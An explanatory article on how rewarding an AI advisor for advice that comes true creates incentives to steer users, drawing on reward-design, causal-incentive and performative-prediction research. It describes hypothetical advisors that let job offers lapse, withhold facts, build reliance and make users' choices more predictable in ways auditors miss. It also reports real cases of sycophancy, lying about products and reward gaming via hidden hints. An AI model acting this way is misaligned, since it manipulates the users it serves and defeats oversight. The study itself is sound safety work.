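# AI advisors that gain control over users so that their advice comes true

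## Why an advisor would be rewarded when its advice comes true

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person, such as which treatment to raise with a doctor or which job to take. Developers can train such a system on what happens after it gives advice. A simple method is to count the advice as a success if the person ends up with the treatment or job the system recommended. This is appealing because an advisor whose recommendations keep working out looks like a good advisor. But the advisor gets the same score whether its recommendation came true because it judged the person and the situation well or because it pushed events towards the outcome it had named.

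People act on advice from AI systems, though not blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), which examines how personalised assistants affect their users over time, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people took moral advice that had bad justifications.

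### Reward, policy and horizon

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to do whatever brought high rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives ChatGPT a prompt, scores the responses against several reward signals, and updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more common.

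The *policy* is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, and training changes it. Saying that an advisor does something "to earn reward" means only that training under this reward makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the advisor wants anything.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward over time, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* recounts. If he is right, a reward for good advice exists in principle. In practice, most of the difficulty is in choosing a reward that the developer or someone else can measure.

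The *horizon* is how far ahead rewards count. A chatbot scored on each reply separately has a horizon of one reply, while an advisor whose score depends on the user's next year has a long one. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rounds count. A reward one round away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two rounds away by γ². When γ is near 0, almost only the present reward matters, but as γ approaches 1, it can be worthwhile to give up reward now for more later. The horizon alone can change what an advisor does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that an advisor rewarded for approval starts to cultivate the user's reliance once its horizon is long enough.

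### People rate advice before they know how it turned out

The easiest way to evaluate advice is to ask users to rate it. But they rate it at the end of the conversation, before signing the lease or starting the job they asked about, so their ratings mostly measure how promising the advice sounds.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, trained with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to roll it back three days later. OpenAI thinks the new signal likely amplified this behavior, though it blames a combination of changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Pre-release tests did not stop the launch. The small group of users who tried the model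 seemed to like it, but their approval could not rule out a fault that came from training the model to be liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in over 500,000 user-rated interactions with another chatbot, Claude. It flagged interactions in which users risked ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. When the transcript showed that a user had already acted on the AI's script, such as by sending a message it had drafted, ratings were well below average, and many of these users wrote that they regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, probably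 because they had not noticed anything wrong.

These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Training on preferences also doesn't always make matters worse. When Sharma and colleagues picked responses with a standard preference model, which predicts the response people would favour, the share of worrying responses barely changed. That model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

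*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that feedback on results helps people tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones. Participants got hints from, or held conversations with, assistants of one kind or the other. Those who received feedback judged the helpful assistants more reliable and less deceptive. Without feedback, ratings of helpful and unhelpful assistants differed on only two measures for conversations and on none for hints. With feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints also fell from 29% to 4% over the introductory trials. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the unhelpful assistant's rate of successful persuasion fell from 61% to 42%, a trend that was not statistically significant.

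Developers and researchers therefore have good reason to look past the first rating, and they have begun to do so. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI promises better measures of long-term usefulness in the real world, not just whether the user liked the answer in the moment. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term user outcomes. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports a broader proposal to count human feedback only if it is based on the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes. But outcomes are slow and awkward to collect. Even *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which scores advice for its longer-term help, relies on raters' predictions of that help rather than observed outcomes.

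### Hindsight simulation

One way around the delay is to simulate the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation" to fix a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's ratings. The paper argues that an evaluator who rates a conversation straight away has to guess how things will turn out, and that the conversation itself influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the future look good.

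1. The chatbot talks with a customer, whom a second language model plays.
2. The customer buys one of three items, or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from an action, supplies the outcome: the television does or does not have the feature the customer needed.
4. The evaluator, who now knows both the conversation and the outcome, compares two such shop visits and picks the better service.
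5. The chatbot trains on these preferences.

The third step matters most because the developer can keep the chatbot's claims out of the world model's prompt. The world model's predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot doesn't control the direction of the errors, so it gains nothing by making false claims.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the evaluator need not look ahead forever. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, ignoring later steps distorts the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a single step. This bound shrinks exponentially as N grows, but it doesn't cover errors in the world model's predictions of the first N steps.

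The experiments covered three settings, an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and course advising. In each, the chatbot saw a table with the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about the features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played both customer and world model. Each setting provided 10,000 comparisons for training. The measure of success, "true utility", was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a suitable but needlessly expensive purchase scored between 0 and 1.

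Training on immediate ratings left customers satisfied with bad purchases. When Llama-2-7B was trained with the PPO algorithm in the marketplace, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model, so the method does not seem to need a very good simulator, at least for questions this simple.

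In one exchange, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the options had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its listing did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K and recommended it, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person made a shopping decision, rated the service, learnt whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers used returns as the measure of regret.

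| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome was known (first column), people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), studied the chatbots trained on immediate feedback and found further evidence that such training makes models more indifferent to truth.

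The training data came from simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked the simulation against people in only ten scenarios, and its preferences matched the human majority in all ten. In one failure they report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model without mentioning one with the same racks for $770. The evaluator saw only the outcome of the purchase, which met the requirement, and so had no way to notice the better option.

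The more important limit here is that these chatbots could do little. They talked to each customer only once and could not alter the stock, the prices or the customer's circumstances. The experiments therefore test whether hindsight discourages lying about an outcome that is already fixed, but not how an advisor behaves when it can change the outcome. None of the chatbots was rewarded for having its recommendation followed.

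### Approval, value and match

"Rewarding good advice" can refer to rewarding any of three quantities. *Approval* is how the user rates the advice. *Value* is how good the result is for the user, and the shopping experiments use true utility as a proxy for it. The advisor receives the *matching reward* when the user's actual outcome equals the outcome it recommended. Hindsight feedback is a form of approval, but the user gives it late enough that it tracks value better.

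The television example shows that the customer's approval, the value he gets, and the match between the advice and his purchase can differ. Suppose he buys the $1,010 set on the chatbot's word, gives the service five stars, and finds at home that the screen is not 8K. Approval is high and the purchase matches the advice, but the value is negative. Now suppose the chatbot honestly recommends the $1,438 set. The customer gives it two stars because of the price, but buys the set and is well served for years. Approval is low, but the value is good and the purchase matches the advice. Or he thanks the chatbot warmly, then buys a suitable set for less from a friend's shop. Approval and value are both high, but a reward for matching would be zero.

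Researchers have paid human advisers in comparable ways. In the die-rolling experiment of *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), some advisers earned £3 if the person who read their advice reported a six, and nothing for any other number. Others earned 50 pence for each point the reader reported, up to £3 for a six.

None of the proposals for outcome-based training described above includes a matching reward, but a developer might still adopt one because the value of advice is hard to observe. Somebody has to find out how the user's life went and judge it by her standards rather than the developer's. A match is a yes-or-no fact that the developer can check in a payroll record or a calendar without asking her. Matching also looks like a decent proxy for value, since people tend to abandon bad recommendations and stick with good ones. And it avoids the flattery problem, because a thumbs-up no longer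 affects the reward.

### Three job offers

Suppose a user has job offers from a hospital near her home, a software start-up, and a bank in another city, and she asks an AI advisor which to accept. The advisor can read her email and send messages on her behalf. Such access is plausible, since OpenAI already lists summarising an inbox among the tasks of its ChatGPT agent. The advisor recommends one of the jobs. Six months later, the developer's system checks where she works and gives the advisor a reward of 1 if she holds the recommended job and 0 otherwise.

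Her opinion of the advice and her happiness at work don't affect the reward. Suppose the advisor recommends the bank. The reward is 1 if she is still working there after six months, even if she is miserable, and 0 if she takes the hospital job and loves it.

Most of what the advisor can do with the user's inbox is help she would want. It can ask the bank about relocation costs, move an interview, or remind her that the start-up's offer expires on Friday. Each of these actions also slightly changes the odds that she ends up in one job rather than another, so a reward for advice that comes true can favour control over her as well as good judgement.

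## How a matching reward makes control of the user pay

A developer can check whether a reward favours control of the user before training anything. The check needs only a sketch of what the advisor can affect and what affects its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version.

### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues draw a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are other relevant variables. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can influence that variable and doing so changes its reward. "Instrumental" means that the variable is a means of getting reward.

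Both halves of the condition are necessary. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, because posting the lecture affects attendance and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has no control incentive on illness among the students, because it affects the results but the lecturer can't influence it. The lecturer also has none on the reviews of their latest paper, because posting the lecture doesn't affect the reviews and the reviews don't affect the results.

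The exact definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the agent's reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward it would get if the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, some d makes

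E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In the lecture example, U(X_d) is the result students would get from a lecture given only in person, but with the attendance an online lecture would have drawn. If this differs from the usual result, attendance matters as a means.

We can use the diagram to find where an incentive could arise without calculating these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, at least one choice of numbers produces an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the reward. Their proof builds a case in which every variable along the path copies the one before it, so the reward equals the decision.

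The test applies to a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the test also covers an advisor that acts over several months. Its limits are that someone must already know what causes what, and that it doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Drawing the diagram for the advisor

In the job-offer example, the decision node covers everything the advisor does: the job it recommends, the way it words the advice, and the emails it sends or leaves unsent. Two arrows lead into the reward, one from the recommendation and one from the job the user holds six months later, because the reward depends on whether they match. The advisor can affect the job she holds in several ways:

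- Its messages and reminders affect which offers stay open, and she can only take an open offer.
- What it tells her or leaves out affects what she believes about each job, and so which one she prefers.
- The way it talks to her affects how readily she follows its advice.

The user's options, information and reliance each lie on a path from the advisor's decision to its reward, so the advisor can have an instrumental control incentive on all three. These categories overlap somewhat. For example, if the advisor persuades her that it is usually right, this changes both a belief and her reliance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows a diagram should contain. But merging two of these nodes would still leave a path from the decision to the reward.

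Her family ties and savings also influence which job she takes, but the advisor can't change them, at least not within six months. It can only learn about them and choose its recommendation accordingly. This is forecasting, and it works through the arrow that runs directly from the recommendation to the reward.

Her welfare fails the test for the opposite reason. The advisor affects it through the job she ends up in, but no arrow leads from her welfare to the reward. The advisor therefore has no incentive to make her miserable or to avoid doing so.

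*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this indifference. A recommender system gets a reward of 1 if the user watches what it shows. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender has access to her preference. She watches anything that suits her preference and anything addictive. Showing her what she prefers and showing her addictive content both earn a reward of 1, so both policies are optimal.

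The two policies tie only if the recommender knows her preference for certain. If it guessed right only 90% of the time, the helpful policy would get an average reward of 0.9, while the addictive one would still get 1. No real advisor can predict a user perfectly, so in realistic cases the addictive policy gets the higher reward.

Some researchers think the instrumental control incentive is too narrow for safety purposes because it leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy shares. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a broader notion of an incentive to influence, which counts some effects that the older definitions treat as side effects. Harm to the user's welfare could be one of them. The narrower definition is enough for the three paths above, because each of them leads to the reward.

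### What each kind of influence is worth

The diagram shows where the incentives are, but comparing them takes numbers. Oberman models advice as a mixture. With probability ε, the user's reliance, she does what the advice directs, and with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway. The chance that the outcome matches the recommendation is then

match rate = εs + (1 − ε)p,

where s is the chance that the recommended outcome occurs when she follows the advice, and p is the chance that she reaches it when she doesn't.

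The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the user, on her own, would take the hospital job with probability 0.5, the start-up job with probability 0.3 and the bank job with probability 0.2. She follows the advice in 20% of cases (ε = 0.2), and when she does, she always ends up in the recommended job (s = 1).

If the advisor recommends the hospital, the match rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Recommending the start-up gives 0.44, and the bank gives 0.36. So even an advisor that exerts no further influence gets the highest match rate by recommending the job she is most likely to take, which may not be the job that would suit her best.

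The advisor can do better by asking her questions first. Suppose it asks whether she needs to stay near her family, and half of users like her say yes. Of those who say yes, 90% would choose the hospital and 10% the start-up. Of those who say no, 10% would choose the hospital, 50% the start-up and 40% the bank. The advisor can now recommend the hospital to the first group and the start-up to the second. On average p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the match rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The advisor has learned more about what each user would choose on her own, without changing that choice.

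The advisor can instead skip the questions, recommend the hospital, and fail to remind her that the start-up's offer expires on Friday. If the offer lapses, she has to choose between the hospital and the bank. Assuming she still favours the hospital over the bank by 5 to 2, p becomes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the match rate is 0.77.

The advisor therefore gets a slightly higher reward by letting an offer lapse than by getting to know her. But in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3), she would have chosen the start-up and now can't. Of those 24 cases in every hundred, she takes the hospital job in about 17, which the developer's system records as good advice, and goes to the bank in the other 7.

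| What the advisor does | ε | p | Match rate | Cases where her own choice is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the hospital | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Asks questions first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0% |
| Lets the start-up's offer lapse | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 24% |
| Gets her to rely on it more | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Removes both rival offers | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 40% |

Raising her reliance to 0.8 gives a still higher chance of a match, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. All three offers remain open, but in 30% of cases she now follows the advice to the hospital when she would previously have picked another job. If both rival offers disappear, the match is certain.

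With s = 1, the advice fails to come true only if she ignores it and then chooses something else, which happens with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). The advisor can guarantee its reward by reducing either factor to zero, either by making her rely on it completely or by leaving her no alternatives. A developer who blocks only one kind of influence leaves the other available.

The formula doesn't include her welfare. The reward is loosely tied to her interests through p, because people tend to choose things that are good for them. Both kinds of influence weaken that tie. At a reliance of 0.2, the match rate is 0.60 for the hospital and 0.36 for the bank, so the advisor loses a lot of reward by recommending a job she is unlikely to want. At a reliance of 0.8, the rates are 0.90 and 0.84, so it loses much less. If the advisor can remove any two offers, it gets the full reward for whichever job it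 recommends. It could recommend the bank and let the other two offers lapse, overriding her choice in 64% of cases, and get the same reward as if it had recommended the hospital.

The advisor can still benefit from its control after the user stops trusting it. Suppose she finds out that it let the start-up's offer lapse, and ignores everything it recommends about her choice of job. Her reliance falls to 0, but the match rate is still 0.71, well above the honest baseline of 0.60, because she still can't take the start-up job. Her distrust could reduce the advisor's reward on later decisions, if those decisions count.

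The example makes some important simplifications. Reliance is the same whichever job the advisor names, although people surely follow advice more readily when they were already leaning that way. The advisor gives up nothing by acting and risks no punishment. Because s is fixed at 1, the advisor also can't earn any reward by helping her succeed in the recommended job. If s were 0.9 because relocation sometimes fell through, fixing the relocation would raise the match rate by 0.02 at a reliance of 0.2 and by 0.08 at a reliance of 0.8. A matching reward therefore encourages some real help, and does so more strongly when the user relies more on the advisor, but it also encourages the advisor to block her other options.

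### Influence through information

Oberman's mixture leaves out a common response to advice. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. She has used the information in the advice to make a new plan, rather than obeying or ignoring it. In the job example, the advisor can change p itself by changing what the user knows.

A standard model of choice between two options shows how much this is worth. Let g be the gap between how good the hospital job and the start-up job seem to her, with the bank out of the picture. In a *logistic* model, she chooses the hospital with probability

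1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

When g is 0, the two jobs seem equally good and she is as likely to choose one as the other. When g is large, her choice is nearly certain. Again with invented numbers, suppose she slightly prefers the hospital, with g = 0.5. The advisor can then predict her choice correctly 62% of the time, or 88% if g rises to 2. At a reliance of 0.2, this raises the match rate from 0.70 to 0.90.

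The advisor could widen the gap by telling her something true and important, such as that the start-up has only four months of funding left, or by leaving out that the hospital job involves working every other weekend. Her choice would be better informed in the first case and less informed in the second, but the advisor would get the same reward if the gap ended up the same.

The reward can even discourage honesty. Suppose she starts out strongly in favour of the hospital, with g = 2, because she has overlooked the weekend work. Telling her about it would reduce the gap to 0.5, making her choice harder to predict and lowering the advisor's match rate from 0.90 to 0.70. A good advisor would help her see when a decision is close, but doing so lowers the advisor's reward.

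An advisor with a matching reward differs from an ordinary persuader, who wants one particular outcome. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a persuader who wants a decision to hit a fixed target, while the decision maker may also consult their own AI assistant. If the advisor believes its recommendation will determine the decision, it recommends the target. If the personal assistant recommends something else, the advisor shifts its own recommendation in the opposite direction to compensate. An advisor with a matching reward wouldn't gain by exaggerating like this, because it scores only if the user ends up with exactly what it recommended.

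The matching reward also doesn't favour either employer. If she leans towards the start-up, with g = −0.5, the advisor can recommend the start-up and push the gap to −2, and its match rate rises just as much as before. A wide gap in either direction increases the reward, and the easiest way to create one is usually to exaggerate a preference she already has.

This makes the influence hard to detect from the outside. Suppose half of all users lean slightly towards the hospital and the other half lean towards the start-up by the same amount. A persuader working for the hospital would change how many people each employer hires, which an auditor could notice. An advisor that widens everyone's gap from 0.5 to 2 in whichever direction they already lean would make each person's decision more predictable but leave the overall split at half and half.

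Researchers have raised the same worry about recommender systems. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system rewarded for clicks might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". These are arguments about what the reward would favour, not observations of a deployed system.

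### Advisors trained on one answer at a time

One objection is that most of this requires a long horizon. If the developer trains the advisor on each answer separately, with a discount factor of 0, the advisor would seem to have no reason to make the user more predictable to earn more reward later.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes this point about recommenders scored on how well they predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. But changing the users improves only later predictions, so a learner that optimizes only its current prediction gains nothing from it.

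The argument is sound for that kind of reward, but it doesn't apply to a matching reward. A prediction about the next click is right or wrong almost at once, but the job advisor's answer is rewarded six months later, and anything that happens in the meantime can affect that reward. The match rates in the table above are all for a single recommendation with no later rounds, so the incentive to let the start-up's offer lapse is just as strong at a discount factor of 0 as at 0.99.

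Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent one step at a time and replaces later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has one on all of them. But the one-step agent still has a control incentive on the immediate state and on the reward for its current action. If that reward depends on which job the user holds in six months, the job becomes part of the single step, and the agent has an incentive to control it.

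The researchers also saw the problem come back in an experiment. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a decision maker then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. They trained the model one step at a time, but in one version they scored each rewrite by the decision that a fixed copy of the decision maker made after reading it. The model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the decision maker used that hint. This didn't happen when a language model rated the rewrites without seeing any outcome.

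Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete way hindsight feedback, the method of Liang and colleagues, can fail. The experiment was small and artificial, and the decision maker was another model rather than a person. But it is relevant here because the agent earned its reward by influencing the other model's later decision, even though it was trained to optimize only one step at a time.

The problem might come from the crude yes-or-no reward, so a designer could ask the advisor to state a probability instead. Forecasters have long been scored with *proper scoring rules*, which are designed so that a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting what she really believes. This guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that do affect it. In one of the paper's models, an event has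 probability p, and announcing a forecast p̂ changes it to αp̂ + (1 − α)p. This is much like the match-rate formula, with α in place of reliance.

Chan proves that no strictly proper scoring rule then makes it optimal to report p, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Forecasters score better by exaggerating, because an exaggerated forecast moves the outcome closer to certainty, and more certain events are easier to score well on. Suppose α is 0.2 and the user has a 70% chance of taking the hospital job. With the common quadratic rule and no audits, Chan's formula gives 77% as the best forecast. Announcing it raises the true chance to 71%. This small effect can't come from a long horizon, because the game has only one round.

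More careful scoring helps only in part. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded, some scoring rules make the highest-scoring forecast almost accurate once its own effect is taken into account. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, such as three job offers. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't rule out control of the user, because an advisor could achieve it by removing both rival offers and then forecasting with 100% confidence that the user will choose the hospital.

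Short horizons remove some incentives. An advisor trained this way gains nothing from building up reliance this year to help next year's advice come true. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step, and deep reliance probably takes many conversations too. But the advisor can still gain from the effects of a single answer. Without access to her inbox it can do less, but telling her "There's no rush with the start-up, so focus on the hospital first" could be enough to make the offer lapse.

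### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

None of this shows that a trained advisor would behave this way. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is *present* if the behaviour would increase the system's reward, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does perform it.

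Their example is a recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. The incentive is present if some types of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden if the training method doesn't capture how recommendations change the user base. Even when the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which posts make people leave, or because improving its predictions increases its reward more.

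The diagram and the match-rate formula show only that the advisor has an incentive to control the user. Whether that incentive is revealed depends on the training. If the developer trains the advisor on old records of other people's job searches, its behaviour can't affect whether an offer lapses, so it can't learn that a lapse raises its reward. If the developer later connects the advisor to real inboxes and keeps training it on what happens, it can learn this. The reward would be the same in both cases, so someone who checked only the reward would miss the difference. Krueger and colleagues find that seemingly harmless changes to the training method can also reveal a previously hidden incentive.

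Once the incentive is revealed, the advisor can learn it without any plan or understanding of the user. Suppose that during training the advisor happens to remind 100 users about the start-up's deadline but not another 100, who all miss it. With the numbers above, about 60 of the first group and 77 of the second end up in the recommended job, so training on these results makes the advisor give fewer reminders.

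In practice the signal would be much weaker. A missing reminder is one small omission among thousands of messages, its effect shows up months later, and many users would remember the deadline anyway. Training also can't reinforce something the system never tries, and a model that starts out conscientious about deadlines may rarely omit one. Farquhar and colleagues found an example of this by accident. In one run of the loan experiment they reversed the sign of a penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality in its summaries, but it still didn't. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this limited what it tried.

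It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a system is pursuing an incentive. An advisor that doesn't mention the start-up's deadline may have learned that staying silent increases its reward, or it may have judged the email unimportant. Ward and colleagues propose a test for intent. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed. An observer can therefore guarantee the outcome in advance and see whether the behaviour changes.

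Ward and colleagues try this on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4's answer was to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user asked the same question but said an ambulance was on its way, the answer was yes. Because the answer changed once help was guaranteed, they conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

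The test can misfire, though, as the same paper shows. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. The job advisor would be hard to test for much the same reason. An observer could arrange for the start-up's offer to expire whatever the advisor does, then see whether the advisor brings it up, but the news that an offer has expired is itself a good reason to mention it.

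## Forecasting the user and steering the user

Telling a user which job she will probably take can change which job she takes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a prediction's causal effect on the thing it predicts *performativity*. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. Traffic predictions can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear will switch to it and fill it.

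The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in 1928. He thought economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public prediction can still come true, as did Herbert Simon the same year. Suppose the advisor announces the chance that the user will take the hospital job. If it announces 0%, the true chance must be at or above that figure, and if it announces 100%, the true chance must be at or below it. If the true chance changes without sudden jumps as the announced figure rises, the two must be equal somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct after the user has heard it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, or a self-fulfilling forecast. There can be several, and an advisor rewarded for accuracy may have reason to prefer one to another.

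### Splitting accuracy into learning and steering

Machine learning usually assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer deploys. *Performative prediction*, a field that dates from 2020, drops this assumption. Its main tool is the *distribution map*, a function D that takes each model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data after θ is deployed. For the job advisor, θ is the whole trained policy, and D(θ) describes the users and the jobs they hold after the policy has advised them.

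A model's *risk* on a set of data is its average loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. Its *performative risk* is its risk on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice here because it both makes the predictions and influences what happens. To separate these roles, let φ be whatever model was in use when the developer collected the existing data. Then

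PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation holds for any θ and φ because it only adds and subtracts the same term. The first term, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, measures how well the new model predicts people as they already are. This is the advisor's forecasting. The bracket is *steering*, the change in error from changing the data. If it is negative, the model has made people easier for it to predict.

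With a matching reward, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a match, so performative risk is 1 minus the match rate. The table splits the invented numbers from the job-offer example this way. The existing data are the choices users would make without an advisor.

| What the advisor does | Error on users' own choices (learning) | Change from steering | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the hospital | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
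| Asks questions first | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Lets the start-up's offer lapse | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gets her to rely on it more | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Removes both rival offers | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Only asking questions improves the learning term. Every row includes some steering, because even a plain recommendation changes what some users do.

The result depends heavily on which existing data the developer uses. Suppose the developer has already deployed the advisor that lets offers lapse, and now evaluates an identical copy against that advisor's records. The copy's error on those records is 0.23, and its steering term is zero because deploying it changes nothing further. Users who lost the start-up's offer appear in the records only as people who took one of the other jobs. To detect the steering, the developer would need data from before the advisor was deployed or from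 people it never advised.

A developer who fits a model to existing data reduces only the learning term. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls this *ex-ante* optimization. In *ex-post* optimization, the developer reduces the whole performative risk, for instance by trying different policies on real users and keeping the one with the lowest error. Training an advisor on old job searches is ex-ante optimization, while letting it keep learning from live inboxes can be ex-post optimization.

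### How much steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues also ask how much a firm can gain by steering. Their answer uses *performative power*, the largest average change that the firm could cause in the people it serves. Let z(u) be the data describing person u at present, and z_f(u) the data that would describe them if the firm took action f. Then performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

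where dist measures how different two data points are. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no single most powerful action.) In the job example, let the distance be 1 if the user ends up in a different job and 0 if she doesn't. P is then the largest share of users whose job the advisor could change.

Let θ_fit be the model that does best on existing data and θ_best the one with the lowest performative risk. Hardt and colleagues prove that

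PR(θ_fit) ≤ PR(θ_best) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit of distance. The proof measures how far the data can move. The existing data may come from an earlier model, whose data lie at most P away from the present situation. Deploying θ_fit moves the data at most P from the present situation too, so the data it was fitted to and the data it produces are at most 2P apart. The same is true of the data that θ_best produces. Each gap of 2P can change the average loss by at most 2LP, and the two together give 4LP.

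Changing one user's job changes the loss on that user by at most 1 under a matching reward, so L is 1. If the advisor can change the job of only one user in a hundred, P is 0.01, and the best steering policy can beat the best forecaster by at most 4 percentage points. An advisor with so little influence must get nearly all of its reward from forecasting.

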